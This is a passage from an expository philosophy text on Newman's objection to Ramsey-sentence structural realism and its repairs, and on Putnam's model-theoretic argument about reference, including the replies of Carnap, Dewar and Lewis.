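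### Zahar and Worrall on the charge of triviality

Zahar offers an example to show that a Ramsey sentence goes beyond observation in a way that has nothing to do with how many things there are. He uses letters, but we can use chemistry. Suppose our theory is that every sample that smells of rotten eggs gives off hydrogen sulphide, and that every sample that gives off hydrogen sulphide blackens silver. The theoretical term is "gives off hydrogen sulphide", so the Ramsey sentence is that there is some property that every sample smelling of rotten eggs has, and that every sample with this property blackens silver.

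The Ramsey sentence is equivalent to the generalisation that every sample that smells of rotten eggs blackens silver. Combining the sentence's two halves gives the generalisation. Conversely, if the generalisation is true, the required property exists, because smelling of rotten eggs is such a property.

Zahar presents Demopoulos and Friedman with a dilemma. They hold that a Ramsey sentence adds only logic and a claim about size to its observational content. Suppose this content consists of reports that particular samples blackened silver and smelled of rotten eggs. However many reports we collect, they do not imply the generalisation that all such samples do so, because there might always be another sample. The Ramsey sentence does imply it, and so adds something substantial. If Demopoulos and Friedman reply that generalisations are observational content too, then the Ramsey sentence in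 this example is itself part of that content, and their thesis is only that it follows from itself.

The dilemma is real, but critics of structural realism can accept its second half. Frigg and Votsis reply that even some instrumentalists, who treat theories as tools for prediction, believe empirical generalisations, so the structural realist has to show that Ramsey sentences go beyond these. The Ramsey sentence in Zahar's own example is a generalisation about smells and silver. It would be true even if hydrogen sulphide did not exist, as long as smelly samples still blackened silver.

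Zahar makes a better point against the ordinary realist. A theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observational consequences and are equally simple and unified. The conditional that leads from the Ramsey sentence back to the full theory ("if there are properties like these, they are radium and decay") implies no observational sentence except truths of logic. So no experiment could give us a reason to believe the full theory rather than its Ramsey sentence. If this is right, anyone who claims to know more than the Ramsey sentence states has to explain where the extra knowledge comes from. But it does not follow that the Ramsey sentence gives us any knowledge of radium, so Zahar's argument challenges ordinary realism without defending structural realism.

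John Worrall, who defended this use of Ramsey sentences with Zahar in 2001, argues in *Miracles and Models* (2007) that structural realism remains viable despite such criticisms. He takes his opponents to rely on the premise that a Ramsey sentence amounts to little more than a condition on the number of things in the universe. Ketland rejects that premise in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, since it contradicts his own theorem. A Ramsey sentence also requires the theory to be empirically adequate, meaning that it has an empirically correct model. In Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, a form of anti-realism, accepting a theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate. Ketland objects that the structural realist adds only a claim about how many things there are, which makes the two positions more or less equivalent.

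The qualifier "more or less" is fair because, as Russell remarked in his letter, a claim about the number of things in the world is not quite so trivial if that number is finite. Discovering exactly how many unobserved things the world contains would be remarkable, but structural realists want to know more about those things than their number.

In another defence, which Frigg and Votsis discuss, Worrall argues that we have access to unobserved things only through our theories, so we can't check directly whether a word matches its object. He would therefore stop asking what each theoretical term refers to and say instead that the mathematical structure of a successful theory reflects reality as a whole. If "radium" doesn't have to pick out a particular thing, it is no objection that it could pick out almost anything. Frigg and Votsis find it hard to see how a theory could reflect the world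 as a whole without matching it term by term at some level, and Worrall hasn't explained how it could. It is also unclear whether he means to give up reference for observational words, but his reply to the charge of triviality depends on "click" referring to clicks.

### How far observation fixes a theoretical word

Demopoulos and Friedman also read Russell's theory as an account of how theoretical words get their reference. Observation determines which things the theory is about, or at least excludes many candidates, and structure is supposed to do the rest. (Hilary Putnam later used a very similar argument to raise doubts about reference in general.)

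For properties of observable things, this can work quite well. Suppose that three of ten samples smell of rotten eggs, and that those three and two others blacken silver. Any set of the samples could in principle be the extension of "gives off hydrogen sulphide", so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates. The theory requires the extension to include the three smelly samples and to lie within the five that blacken silver. Only two samples are left in doubt, so there are four candidates. If only the three smelly samples had blackened silver, there would be one. Even then we would know only the term's extension, which does not fix its meaning.

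Observation does much less to fix the meaning of words that apply only to unobserved things. If one interpretation fits, we can rearrange the unobserved things in any way, adjust the extensions of the theoretical and mixed predicates to match, and get another that fits equally well. More observations rule out some theories and may show that there must be more unobserved things, but they do not determine which of these things are the radium atoms. A translator in this position might agree with a foreign physicist about every click a radiation counter will ever make and still have no grounds for translating the physicist's word for radium as "radium" rather than "chlorine".

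## Attempts to repair the Ramsey sentence

A Ramsey sentence is easy to make true because its variables can stand for any list of things, or of pairs of things, as if it were a property or relation. Philosophers have tried to fix this by restricting what the variables can stand for, adding a rule for choosing among the candidate properties and relations, and requiring that the candidates be connected by law.

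### Carnap's founded relations

Carnap came upon Newman's problem independently in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (*The Logical Structure of the World*, 1928). He wanted to define every concept of science from a single relation among one person's experiences, which he called recollected similarity. It holds between an earlier and a later experience when the person remembers the earlier one and recognises that the two are partly alike. Carnap thought that the content of experience differs from person to person, so people can agree on what scientific words refer to only by describing structure. For example, he defined the visual field as the only class of sensations constructed from recollected similarity that has five dimensions (two for place and three for colour).

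As Demopoulos and Friedman point out, this goes further than Russell, who would have turned only the theoretical terms into variables. Carnap meant to replace every non-logical word, which in the end had to include "recollected similarity" itself, or Rs for short. His plan was to discover the logical properties of Rs by experience. For instance, it never holds in both directions, and exactly one five-dimensional class can be constructed from it. He would then collect these properties into a formula Γ(R), with a variable R, and define

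Rs = (ιR) Γ(R)

The symbol ι means "the one and only", so Rs would be the one and only relation with these properties.

Carnap saw why this fails. Swapping B and C in Newman's ring of four acquaintances gives a new list that pairs A with C, C with B, B with D and D with A. The new relation also forms a ring, so "the relation that forms a ring" does not pick out acquaintance. Rearranging the experiences likewise turns Rs into other lists of pairs with the same structure.

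His remedy, in sections 153 to 155, was to admit only "founded" relations. He described these provisionally as relations that are natural and that we can experience, unlike arbitrary lists of pairs. The definition becomes

Rs = (ιR) (found(R) ∧ Γ(R))

This excludes the rearranged ring, provided that nothing but our rearrangement connects A with C. But it puts an undefined word, "founded", into a definition that was supposed to contain only logical ones. Carnap tentatively suggested counting foundedness as a basic concept of logic. He argued that it belongs to no particular subject matter, since we need founded relations to describe any domain.

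Demopoulos and Friedman call it absurd to regard this as a purely logical formula. They side with Newman, who had refused to treat "importance" the way Carnap treated foundedness. They give little argument, but Carnap's own reasoning supplies one. Acquaintance and its rearranged copy share all their logical properties, so if only one is founded, the difference cannot be logical. Generality doesn't make a concept logical either. For example, the concept of cause is used in physics, biology and economics, but it is not a logical concept.

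Even if we accept "founded" without a definition, Carnap's definition still requires that exactly one founded relation satisfy Γ. Suppose that A has played chess with C, C with B, B with D and D with A, and that the other two pairs have never played. Acquaintance and chess are then both founded rings, so the relation is not unique and the definition fails again. Demopoulos and Friedman wonder why Carnap insisted on uniqueness. He could have said only that some relation satisfies Γ, which needs no non-logical words. But Newman's objection would then have applied in its original form.

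Foundedness would also have been less useful to Russell than to Carnap. Carnap's Rs relates experiences, so we can at least ask whether a person experiences it. Russell needed to distinguish among relations between unperceived events, which nobody experiences, so he could only have called some of them "natural".

### The Carnap sentence and the epsilon operator

By the late 1950s, Carnap had taken up the Ramsey sentence and was using it to divide a theory into a factual part and a conventional part. Write Ram(T) for the Ramsey sentence of a theory T. Then

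T is equivalent to Ram(T) ∧ (Ram(T) → T)

The conditional on the right is now called the Carnap sentence. Together, the two parts are logically equivalent to T. For the radium theory, the Carnap sentence is that if any two properties play the roles in the Ramsey sentence, then being a radium atom and decaying do. It has no observable consequences, so Carnap treated it as a convention about how to use "radium" and "decays". He assigned all the factual content to the Ramsey sentence.

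Carnap kept the theoretical terms mainly for convenience. Friedman (2012), in *Carnap's Philosophical Neutrality Between Realism and Instrumentalism*, cites Carnap's example of an object with a mass of five grams. To report this without the word "mass", a physicist would need an immensely long sentence containing every postulate of the theory.

If several pairs of properties fit the radium theory, the Carnap sentence doesn't settle which pair the two words stand for. For this Carnap borrowed an operator from the mathematician David Hilbert. The expression εx Fx stands for some thing that is F, if there is one, without indicating which:

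∃x Fx → F(εx Fx)

Gogianu illustrates this in *Carnap Sentences and the Newman Problem* with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If the operator selects one of them and we call it a, we know that a is 1, 2 or 3, but we can't say whether a = 1.

When applied to a theory, the operator selects one property for each theoretical term, and it must select them together. "Radium atom" and "decays" satisfy the radium theory as a pair, and so do "oxygen atom in the Moon" and "more than a metre below the Moon's surface". If we took "radium atom" from the first pair and "more than a metre below the Moon's surface" from the second, there might be nothing with both properties.

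Carnap liked the vagueness. In a 1959 lecture, which Psillos edited as *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, he said that such a definition gives "just so much specification as we can give, and not more." Physicists could later add postulates that made the meaning of the same word more specific.

Gogianu thinks the operator removes much of Newman's problem because it selects things that satisfy the theory, not just any set of objects. But the candidates in Newman's argument, including the oxygen atoms in the Moon, already satisfy the Ramsey sentence, so the operator excludes none of them.

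Gogianu concedes that the operator fails to single out individual objects. You might refer to "the neighbour across the hall with tiny black eyes and greasy hair", unaware that the neighbours are twins. The description is worded as if it fits one person, but it fits two. You could discover the mistake by meeting them both. With unobserved things, we often have no way of checking whether a description fits more than one of them.

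### Why Newman's result does not trouble Carnap

Friedman (2009), in *Carnap on Theoretical Terms*, argues that Newman's result is not a problem for Carnap. According to that result, a Ramsey sentence has almost no factual content beyond its agreement with observation. This is an objection only if the original theory had more factual content than that, and Carnap held that it did not.

Psillos finds this unacceptable. If Newman is right, he argues, it is trivially true that there are electrons, whereas a theory of electrons could surely be false even if it agrees with every observation. Friedman replies that Carnap's account rules out that possibility. If the Ramsey sentence is true, there are suitable values for the theoretical terms, and the convention assigns some of these values to the terms, which makes the theory true as well. This also rules out van Fraassen's constructive empiricism,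 which requires that a theory can be empirically adequate without being true.

Carnap took the values of the variables to be mathematical objects, so he did not have to worry about what the variables stand for. He treated a point of space-time as four real numbers and the electromagnetic field as a function that assigns numbers to those points. The philosopher Carl Hempel had observed in 1958 that a Ramsey sentence still asserts the existence of hypothetical entities. Carnap agreed, but answered that the entities were numbers, classes of numbers and so on. He said it was still a factual claim that observable events are correlated with numbers in a particular way. Since there are always plenty of numbers, we no longer learn anything about the physical world from the size condition in Ketland's theorem.

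Carnap thought of a theory as more than a list of observations, and Friedman takes him to count the inductive links between observations as part of a theory's empirical content. Suppose a physicist sees iron filings cling to a bar, infers that the bar is a magnet, and predicts that moving it will induce a current in a nearby wire. The inference from the filings to the magnet is inductive, and it uses the theoretical term "magnet". The logician William Craig had shown how to axiomatise a theory's observational consequences without theoretical terms, but Hempel pointed out that this loses the inductive link between the filings and the current.

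This is a good defence of Carnap, but it accepts Newman's result and gives up the realist's claim to know more. It also leaves "radium" with an arbitrary referent. Friedman suggests that Carnap can still allow that physicists keep learning about the same things, because each new postulate narrows the choice of referent, ideally until only one candidate remains. But "radium" applies to some unobserved things and not to others, and new postulates cannot narrow the choice to one for such a word as long as the other theoretical terms are variables too. Chlorine atoms could still take the place of radium atoms, as with the speck of radium chloride.

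### Demopoulos and the reality of atoms

Demopoulos extended Newman's argument to Carnap in papers of 2003 and 2007. He complained that Carnap's Ramsey sentences are "almost analytic", meaning that they follow logically from the observational facts once we assume that enough objects exist. Friedman answered that the complaint presupposes a realist view of what a theory's content ought to be. Demopoulos (2011), in *On Extending “Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology” to the Realism/Instrumentalism Controversy*, supports the realist intuition with a case from the history of physics. The case concerns whether matter consists of atoms, the question Newman had put to Russell.

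In the nineteenth century, many doubted that evidence could ever settle whether atoms exist, and some regarded atoms as useful fictions. Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin settled the question by studying Brownian motion, the irregular movement of tiny grains in a liquid. They used independent kinds of evidence to obtain new values for the diameter of molecules and for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Perrin also pointed out that a grain denser than water sometimes rises by itself, which turns some of the water's heat into work. This would be impossible if the second law of thermodynamics had no exceptions, an assumption the atomists' main rivals had relied on.

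Carnap wanted to replace asking whether theoretical entities are real with asking whether we prefer a language with theoretical terms. But atoms are theoretical entities, so this would make their existence a matter of linguistic preference. Demopoulos finds this unsatisfactory because Einstein and Perrin used ordinary scientific methods to answer the question of whether atoms exist. He would let evidence decide that question. The only question he would leave to choice is the philosophical one of whether a theory's truth amounts to more than our being warranted in asserting it.

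Carnap has a partial answer. The atomists and their opponents disagreed about what happens to grains under a microscope. A Ramsey sentence preserves that disagreement, so Carnap can agree that Perrin's measurements favoured one theory over the other. But Perrin concluded that molecules exist, and on Carnap's account a suitable set of mathematical objects would also have made Perrin's theory true.

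Demopoulos also locates the fault differently in these later papers. In 1985, he and Friedman had written mainly about Russell, although they noted that the logical positivists faced a parallel difficulty. In *Three Views of Theoretical Knowledge* (2011), Demopoulos attributes a common "structuralist thesis" to Russell, Ramsey and Carnap, despite their great differences, and takes up the technical gap in the 1985 argument that the row of haunted posts exposed. In the paper on atoms, he identifies a contentious assumption shared by all reconstructions that use Ramsey sentences: that our understanding of theoretical words is incomplete in a way that our understanding of observational words is not. If this assumption is to blame, giving up realism, as Carnap did, does not solve the problem. Demopoulos does not refute the assumption there, but he returned to the subject in *On Theories* (2017),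 which moves from Ramsey sentences to Perrin's argument for molecules.

### Adding physical necessity

In *Ramseyfication and Theoretical Content* (2006), the philosophers Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi point out that science does more than report which properties occur together. Some properties depend on others, some explain others, and some are connected by law. An ordinary Ramsey sentence cannot express this. They propose to add operators such as L, "it is physically necessary that". For radium, this might give

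∃X ∃Z {L ∀x [(Xx ∧ Zx) → ∃y Cy] ∧ ∃x (Xx ∧ Zx)}

or, in words, there are two properties such that something has both, and it is physically necessary that if anything has both, there is a click. The oxygen atoms in the Moon no longer qualify. They could be exactly where they are, a metre or more down, while every counter stayed silent, so there is no law connecting them with the click.

But we can again choose properties that make the new sentence true, this time by replacing "is an oxygen atom in the Moon" with "is an oxygen atom in the Moon, in a universe where some counter clicks". Nothing has this property in a universe where no counter clicks, so it is necessary that if anything has it, some counter clicks. Counters do click in our universe, so many oxygen atoms in the Moon have it. The new sentence is therefore true for reasons unrelated to radium.

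Neil Dewar proves a general result of this kind in a 2016 draft of *Ramsey equivalence*. To evaluate a statement about necessity, logicians consider every physically possible world, and a variable such as X receives an extension in each. If nothing restricts these extensions, we can choose them separately for each world, just as Newman did for one. If we put L in front of everything after the quantifiers, the resulting sentence is true as long as every physically possible world matches some model of the theory in its observational facts and in how many things it contains. The operator therefore adds the requirement that the theory fit possible observations as well as actual ones, but it does not determine which unobserved things are radium atoms.

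Melia and Saatsi could reply that "oxygen atom in a universe where some counter clicks" is not a genuine property. But that reply would rely on restricting the variables to genuine properties, which they argue against.

Smithson raises two other difficulties, which he does not regard as conclusive. One concerns the history of science. Structural realists such as Worrall adopt their view partly because successful theories have often turned out to be false while their equations survived, at least approximately. Newton's law of gravitation survives as a limiting case of relativity. But physicists once thought it held of any two massive bodies and now know it breaks down for extremely massive ones, so the claim that it holds necessarily did not survive. Augustin Fresnel's equations for light passing between two media, Worrall's favourite example of preserved structure, also fail for very intense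 light.

The other difficulty is how to choose the operator. Physical law connects an electron's spin with the force on it in a magnetic field, while a stricter kind of necessity connects being water with being H₂O. Someone who had only the Ramsey sentence of an unknown theory could not tell which operator belonged where without knowing what the theoretical terms mean, and a structural realist claims not to know that.

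The problem of choosing the operator affects anyone who hopes to fix the meaning of theoretical words by structure, because we must understand some of those words before we can apply the repair. The historical point matters only to people who want their beliefs to survive the next scientific revolution.

### Restricting the variables to a privileged class

We could instead let the variables range only over privileged properties and relations, such as natural ones. Psillos objects that a structural realist who does this must know which classes are natural, which is more than knowing structure. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, doubts this because mathematicians describe an abstract group, a set with a way of combining its members, by singling out certain triples of members. A group is as clear a case of structure as we have, so structure itself seems to require privileging some classes.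 But Dewar argues that the restricted Ramsey sentence fails even if structural realists are entitled to the restriction.

If a Ramsey sentence captures a theory's structural content, then two theories should have the same structural content exactly when their Ramsey sentences are logically equivalent. With unrestricted variables, this test is far too lenient, since two theories pass if they allow the same observations and the same numbers of things. With restricted variables, a model must specify both which things there are and which lists are privileged. This blocks Newman's argument. For example, in a domain with one member, the claim that there is exactly one thing and that it has some privileged property is true if the model specifies a privileged property of that member and false if it specifies none. The claim's truth therefore no longer depends only on how many things there are.

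The test is now too strict. Suppose one theory is that some particle is charged, and another is that some particle is not neutral, where "neutral" means "not charged". Each translates perfectly into the other. The Ramsey sentence of the first is that something has a privileged property, and that of the second is that something lacks a privileged property. In a model where the only privileged property belongs to everything, the first sentence is true and the second is false. The test therefore counts the theories as different, although they differ only in which of two words they take as basic. This is awkward for structural realists, who want structure to stay the same under such changes of vocabulary.

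The obvious correction is to require that any property definable from privileged properties is also privileged. If "charged" is privileged, so are "not charged" and "charged and heavy". The test now equates the two theories about charge, but it also equates theories that it should distinguish. For example, "every particle is either charged or not charged" is trivially true, whereas "every neutrino has mass" is a substantial claim. If "neutrino" and "has mass" are both theoretical terms, the Ramsey sentence of the second theory is that there are privileged properties X and Y such that whatever has X has Y. This is always true, because X and Y can be the same property, so the corrected test treats the two theories as equivalent.

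Dewar thinks further adjustments are unlikely to help. Allowing more definitions makes the test more lenient, and allowing fewer brings back cases like the one about charge. He suggests that what matters is whether two translations undo each other. We can translate both "neutrino" and "has mass" as "charged", and translate "charged" back as "neutrino". "Has mass" then comes back as "neutrino", so the distinction between the two terms has been lost. A Ramsey sentence cannot capture this loss, whichever class we choose as privileged.

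Closing the privileged class under definition may also revive Newman's argument. If we can name every member of a domain, we can define any finite list by writing "this or that or the other", and any infinite one if we allow infinitely long definitions. Without names, what we can define depends largely on the domain's symmetry. In the ring of four acquaintances, everyone has the same position, so we cannot use acquaintance to define either of the other two rings. But if the four differ in height and "taller than" is privileged, we can describe each person as the tallest, the second tallest and so on, and use these descriptions to define all three rings. Melia and Saatsi argue that worlds with much symmetry are extremely rare. In most worlds, then, the class would again include every relation unless we limit the language of definition.

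Someone who believes in natural properties for independent reasons can resist part of this. If "charged" stands for a natural property and "neutral" does not, the two theories about charge may really differ, because they disagree about which property is basic. The strict test would then be right, but it would no longer help a structural realist.

Dewar concludes that structural realists should stop looking for a sentence that contains only the structural part of a theory, and should instead say when two theories have the same structure. He suggests mutual translation as a plausible test, perhaps with the translation of observational words fixed in advance. This may well be the right test for comparing theories, but it does not determine which translation is correct. Suppose the whole theory is that some particles are charged and some are not, and its foreign counterpart is that some particles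 are G and some are not. We can translate G as "charged" or as "not charged". Either translation can be reversed, and the two theories match exactly under both.

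## Putnam's version: too many ways for words to refer

Newman's argument was about what Russell could know. In the late 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam used much the same construction to ask what makes the word "cat" refer to cats. Suppose "radium" means whatever plays the radium role in our theory. If almost anything can play that role, then knowing that something plays it tells us very little, as Newman pointed out. It also follows that nothing connects the word with radium rather than with the other candidates, and that the theory can hardly be false, because "radium" refers to whatever makes it true.

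### From one name to a whole language

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, starts with a case in which descriptions do give a word its referent. A detective announces that Jack the Ripper did various things. He is partly hypothesizing that one person did them all and partly deciding that the name will refer to that person. The description need not fit perfectly, and it may mention causes. The detective can also introduce several names at once. If he suspects a couple, whom he calls Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher, a single account of what each did and how they are related gives both names their referents. Carnap treated theoretical terms such as "radium" and "decays" similarly.

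Sometimes two candidates fit equally well. In an example Lewis takes from the philosopher Hartry Field, Newton's word "mass" corresponds about equally well to two quantities that relativity distinguishes. Lewis accepts this moderate indeterminacy, in which the rival interpretations have much in common.

The detective's method can give new words a reference only if older words, such as "murder", already have one. It doesn't explain how the older words got theirs. One answer is that all our words got their reference in the same way and at the same time. Lewis calls this view global descriptivism. On this view, the correct interpretation of our language is whichever one makes our total theory, meaning everything we say and believe, true or nearly true. If several interpretations do so, they are all correct. No older vocabulary remains to fix what the rest refers to, as "click" did in the Ramsey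 sentence about radium.

### Making a theory true

In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) argued against what he called metaphysical realism. On this view, truth does not depend on what we could ever find out, so even an ideal theory that is simple, elegant and plausible and predicts every observation correctly might be false. For example, we might all be brains in a vat.

Putnam assumes that the world contains infinitely many things and that the ideal theory implies as much. His argument then goes as follows:

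1. The ideal theory is consistent, so it has a model, and it has one with exactly as many members as there are things in the world.
2. Pair the members of this model one-to-one with the things in the world.
3. Use the pairing to reinterpret every word. If "cat" applied to certain members of the model, it now refers to the things paired with them, and likewise for relations.
4. Under this interpretation, which Putnam calls SAT, the theory is true of the world.

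A small example shows how little a theory's truth can depend on what the world is like. In a world of three things, a cat, a dog and a stone, our whole theory might be that there are exactly two cats and that one of them chases the other. We would ordinarily call this false, but it is consistent, and the numbers 1, 2 and 3 form a model of it if "cat" applies to 1 and 2 and "chases" holds only from 1 to 2. If we then pair 1 with the dog, 2 with the stone and 3 with the cat, "cat" refers to the dog and the stone, "chases" holds only from the dog to the stone, and the theory is true. The five other ways of pairing the numbers with the three things also make it true.

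A realist will object that SAT is not the interpretation we intended. Putnam asks what "intended" could mean here. SAT makes the ideal theory true, so it meets every theoretical requirement. It also agrees with observation, in the sense that "there is a cow in front of me" is true under SAT whenever there seems to be a cow in front of me. If there is no further requirement, SAT is as good as any other interpretation, and the idea that the ideal theory might be false makes no sense.

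Even with agreement in this sense, "cow" can still refer under SAT to something other than cows. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) therefore gives a version in which observational words keep their extensions. He takes the set of things and events that people can observe, interpreted generously, and requires "red", "touches" and so on to apply correctly within it. He also assumes that the theory names each observable thing and implies every observational truth about those things. Any model of the theory then has a member for each observable thing, and we can replace that member with the thing itself. The rest of the model is as unconstrained as before. Even "touches" is unconstrained outside the observable set, so its meaning does not carry over to molecules.

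In this version, words for visible animals have a fixed reference. But Putnam repeats the argument counting only sensations as observable, as Russell had counted only percepts, and what "cat" and "dog" refer to then varies from one model to the next. He thinks reference to a person's past sensations is no more fixed, since all the person has now is talk about them.

### How little logic the argument needs

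Putnam emphasized the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result about the sizes of models in first-order logic, but Lewis replies that the argument needs no major theorem. By one standard definition, a consistent theory is one that has a model. The rest of the argument is Newman's construction, which works in any world with enough things, and Lewis credits Newman with having anticipated Putnam. The theorem adds only that any infinite number of things is enough. Without it, Putnam would still have shown that an ideal theory can be wrong only about how many things there are, which Lewis already finds incredible.

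The proof also doesn't assume that the theory is ideal. The construction made the theory about the two cats true, even though that theory was far from ideal. So global descriptivism implies that any consistent theory is true in a large enough world, even a theory that gets all its predictions wrong. Lewis suspects that Putnam had a different version in mind, in which our words refer to whatever would make some future, perfected theory true. In the same way, the detective might use "Jack the Ripper" to mean the person described in the final account of the case, even if nobody ever writes that account. This version guarantees that the perfected theory is true but allows our present theories to be false.

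Van Fraassen (1997), in another paper called *Putnam's Paradox*, considers an apparent counterexample to the argument. In a language whose only non-logical word is "water", a theory implies, for every number n, that at least n things are water and at least n things are not. Suppose the world contains infinitely many things but only finitely many of them are water. Then the theory looks plainly false. But it comes out true if we divide the things in the world into two infinite collections and let "water" refer to one of them. Anyone who protests that this collection is not water has assumed that "water" refers to water. As van Fraassen observes, such a counterexample only shifts the burden to the question of what constrains an interpretation.

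Lewis concludes that global descriptivism is false. He thinks Putnam gives us no reason to doubt that the world has many parts, or that these parts fall into classes. If anything, there are too many classes, which makes it too easy for a theory to be true.

### Cats and cherries

Another form of the argument begins with an interpretation we are happy with and produces a rival. Putnam's example in 1980 was to let "cat" refer to dogs and "dog" to cats, and to adjust all the other words to match. In general, take any permutation π of the domain, meaning a one-to-one pairing of the domain with itself. Let each name that referred to a now refer to π(a), and give each predicate F the new extension

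F′ = {π(x) : x is in the extension of F}

Suppose Nana is a cat. "Nana is a cat" was true under the original interpretation because Nana was in the extension of "cat". It is still true under the new one because "Nana" now refers to π(Nana), which is in the new extension of "cat". Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep their truth values, since the permutation only rearranges objects within the same domain. So even a complete list of which sentences are true, in a language as rich as we like, does not determine what any name or predicate refers to, apart from predicates that apply to everything or to nothing.

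One might reply that meaning depends on more than which sentences happen to be true. People who understand "a cat is on a mat" also know in what circumstances it would be true. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that this does not help. He reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" so that their referents depend on the circumstances, and left "on" alone:

| Circumstances | "Cat" refers to | "Mat" refers to | "A cat is on a mat" |
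|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| Some cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

On the new interpretation, the sentence is true in the first row because a cherry is on a tree, and false in the third because no cherry is ever on a quark. The last column is the same under the ordinary interpretation, so the sentence has the same truth value on both interpretations in every possible world. But our own world belongs in the first row, so on the new interpretation "cat" refers to cherries in our world.

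Putnam proved that we can do the same for a whole language. We choose a permutation separately for each possible world and use it to reinterpret every word in that world. Neil Dewar's proof about Ramsey sentences with a necessity operator relied on the same freedom to choose separately for each world.

Being a "cat" in the new sense seems an odd property, because whether a cherry has it depends on where cats and other cherries are. Putnam answered that the oddness is relative to our choice of basic words. Someone who grew up with the new senses could define our "cat" only by a similar list of cases, and would find our property the odd one. He is right about the definitions, but they alone do not settle whether one of the two properties is more natural.

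The permutation argument poses a more serious problem for a translator than the radium argument, in which agreement about every click left undetermined what the words for unobserved things refer to. A translator could correctly match every foreign sentence with an English sentence that is true in exactly the same possible circumstances, and still not have determined which foreign word refers to cats.

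### What Newman and Putnam hold fixed

Demopoulos and Friedman compare the two arguments by what each takes as fixed. Both Newman and Putnam fix the domain, so neither argument depends on confusing things in the world with numbers. Newman also fixes the structure completely, so the rival relations in his argument are all isomorphic to the original. In the argument from a consistent theory, Putnam fixes only which sentences are true, so the rival interpretations need only be elementarily equivalent, meaning that they make the same first-order sentences true.

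Isomorphic interpretations are always elementarily equivalent, but elementarily equivalent interpretations need not be isomorphic. For example, suppose the endless row of fence posts is extended by placing another endless stretch of posts, with no first or last, after all the numbered ones. The longer row satisfies the same first-order sentences about the order of posts. But each added post has infinitely many posts before it, while every post in the original row has only finitely many, so no one-to-one pairing of the two rows preserves the order.

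Newman's result is therefore formally stronger. A realist could hope to escape Putnam's argument from consistency because the unwanted interpretations might get the structure wrong in some way that first-order sentences can't express, in which case fixing the structure would eliminate them. Newman had already shown that rival interpretations remain even when the structure is fixed. Demopoulos and Friedman say they don't want to stress this difference much, and the permutation argument is a good reason not to, since a permutation also produces an isomorphic interpretation.

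Demopoulos and Friedman see a bigger difference in what Newman and Putnam wanted to show. Newman was criticising one theory of knowledge, while Putnam hoped to overturn realism in general. Demopoulos and Friedman could not find or construct a clear statement of how Putnam's argument would do that. They concluded, more cautiously, that Russell, and the positivists who thought of theories as only partly interpreted, were wrong about how theoretical words refer.

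### "Just more theory"

Many philosophers would answer Putnam by pointing to causes. Cats prompt us to say "cat", and cherries do not. Putnam replied in 1977 that how "causes" can refer to one definite relation is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" can refer to cats. In 1980 he added that including a causal theory of reference in our total theory is "just adding more theory", and the argument also applies to the enlarged theory.

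For example, a permutation might swap each cat with a particular cherry and leave everything else where it is. Total theory now includes the sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'". Under the new interpretation, "cats" refers to those cherries, and "cause" refers to a relation that holds between a cherry and an utterance when the cat paired with that cherry caused the utterance. The sentence is still true. So is "The word 'cat' refers to cats", because "refers" now stands for a relation between the word and the cherries. Putnam pictures the realist holding up a sign that reads COW, then REFERS, then CAUSES, each of which needs interpreting as much as the last.

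Philosophers have proposed other constraints too. The survey in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* mentions second-order logic and rigid designators, which are expressions that refer to the same thing in every possible situation. Putnam met all these proposals with the same reply, and much of the later literature is about whether he was entitled to it. (Shamik Dasgupta came to his defence as recently as 2026.)

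Lewis thinks the reply rests on a misunderstanding. Putnam treats any proposed constraint as a demand that an interpretation make our description of the constraint true, whereas the realist demands that the interpretation conform to the constraint itself. If the constraint is causal, the permuted interpretation makes our sentences about causes true but still violates the constraint, because it assigns cherries to "cat", and cherries do not cause us to say "cat".

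The same distinction applies outside reference. We could reinterpret the words in a physiology textbook so that "stomach" refers to cherries and every sentence stays true. This wouldn't affect digestion, which doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the textbook. Similarly, if a causal connection between cats and the word "cat" makes the word refer to cats, it can do so whether or not anyone has described it.

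Putnam's defender will say that the realist has just used the words "cause" and "cherries" and has no right to assume that they refer as usual. In Lewis's account of such a debate, a challenger asks how determinate reference is possible, and a respondent describes a constraint on reference. The challenger then asks what gives the words of that description their reference. Repeating the answer begs the question, and a different answer invites the same challenge. Lewis admits that the respondent cannot win by these rules, but he argues that the respondent's account may still be correct, and that its words may refer determinately because of the very constraint they describe.

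This is persuasive as a defence. The challenger has shown only that nobody can establish a constraint to the satisfaction of someone who doubts every word used to state it, not that any constraint fails. Sceptics about logic and knowledge can make similar demands, and most of us do not conclude that there is no logic or knowledge.

Lewis finds a better motive behind "just more theory". Language is a human convention, so it is natural to think that a theory of reference is true because we have chosen, perhaps implicitly, to refer in that way. Putnam wrote that "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If that were right, any constraint on reference would have to come from something we say or think, which we could add to total theory, and Putnam's argument would succeed. Lewis agrees that this would follow, but he rejects Putnam's claim. He holds that what we say and think determines neither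 what our words refer to nor how their reference gets fixed.

In a 1993 paper listed by PhilPapers, David Anderson defended Putnam against the charge of begging the question. He argued that Putnam's argument is a reductio, which derives an absurdity from an opponent's own assumptions. That is a reasonable account of what Putnam was doing, but it means the argument works only against opponents who hold those assumptions. It is effective against a realist who thinks we fix reference entirely by our own stipulations, but not against Lewis, who rejects that view.

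Putnam wanted to give up the picture that creates the problem, on which we first describe everything about how people use a language and then ask for its interpretation, as if something were still missing. He proposed that understanding a sentence is knowing how to verify it. We can then dismiss the interpretation that swaps cats and dogs simply because we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs. Van Fraassen likewise finds Putnam's argument simple and right but resists Lewis's metaphysical way out of it. An English speaker who says, "Perhaps my word 'cat' refers to cherries," is certainly hard to make sense of. This explains why speakers cannot seriously doubt that "cat" refers to cats, but it does not explain what makes the word refer to them.

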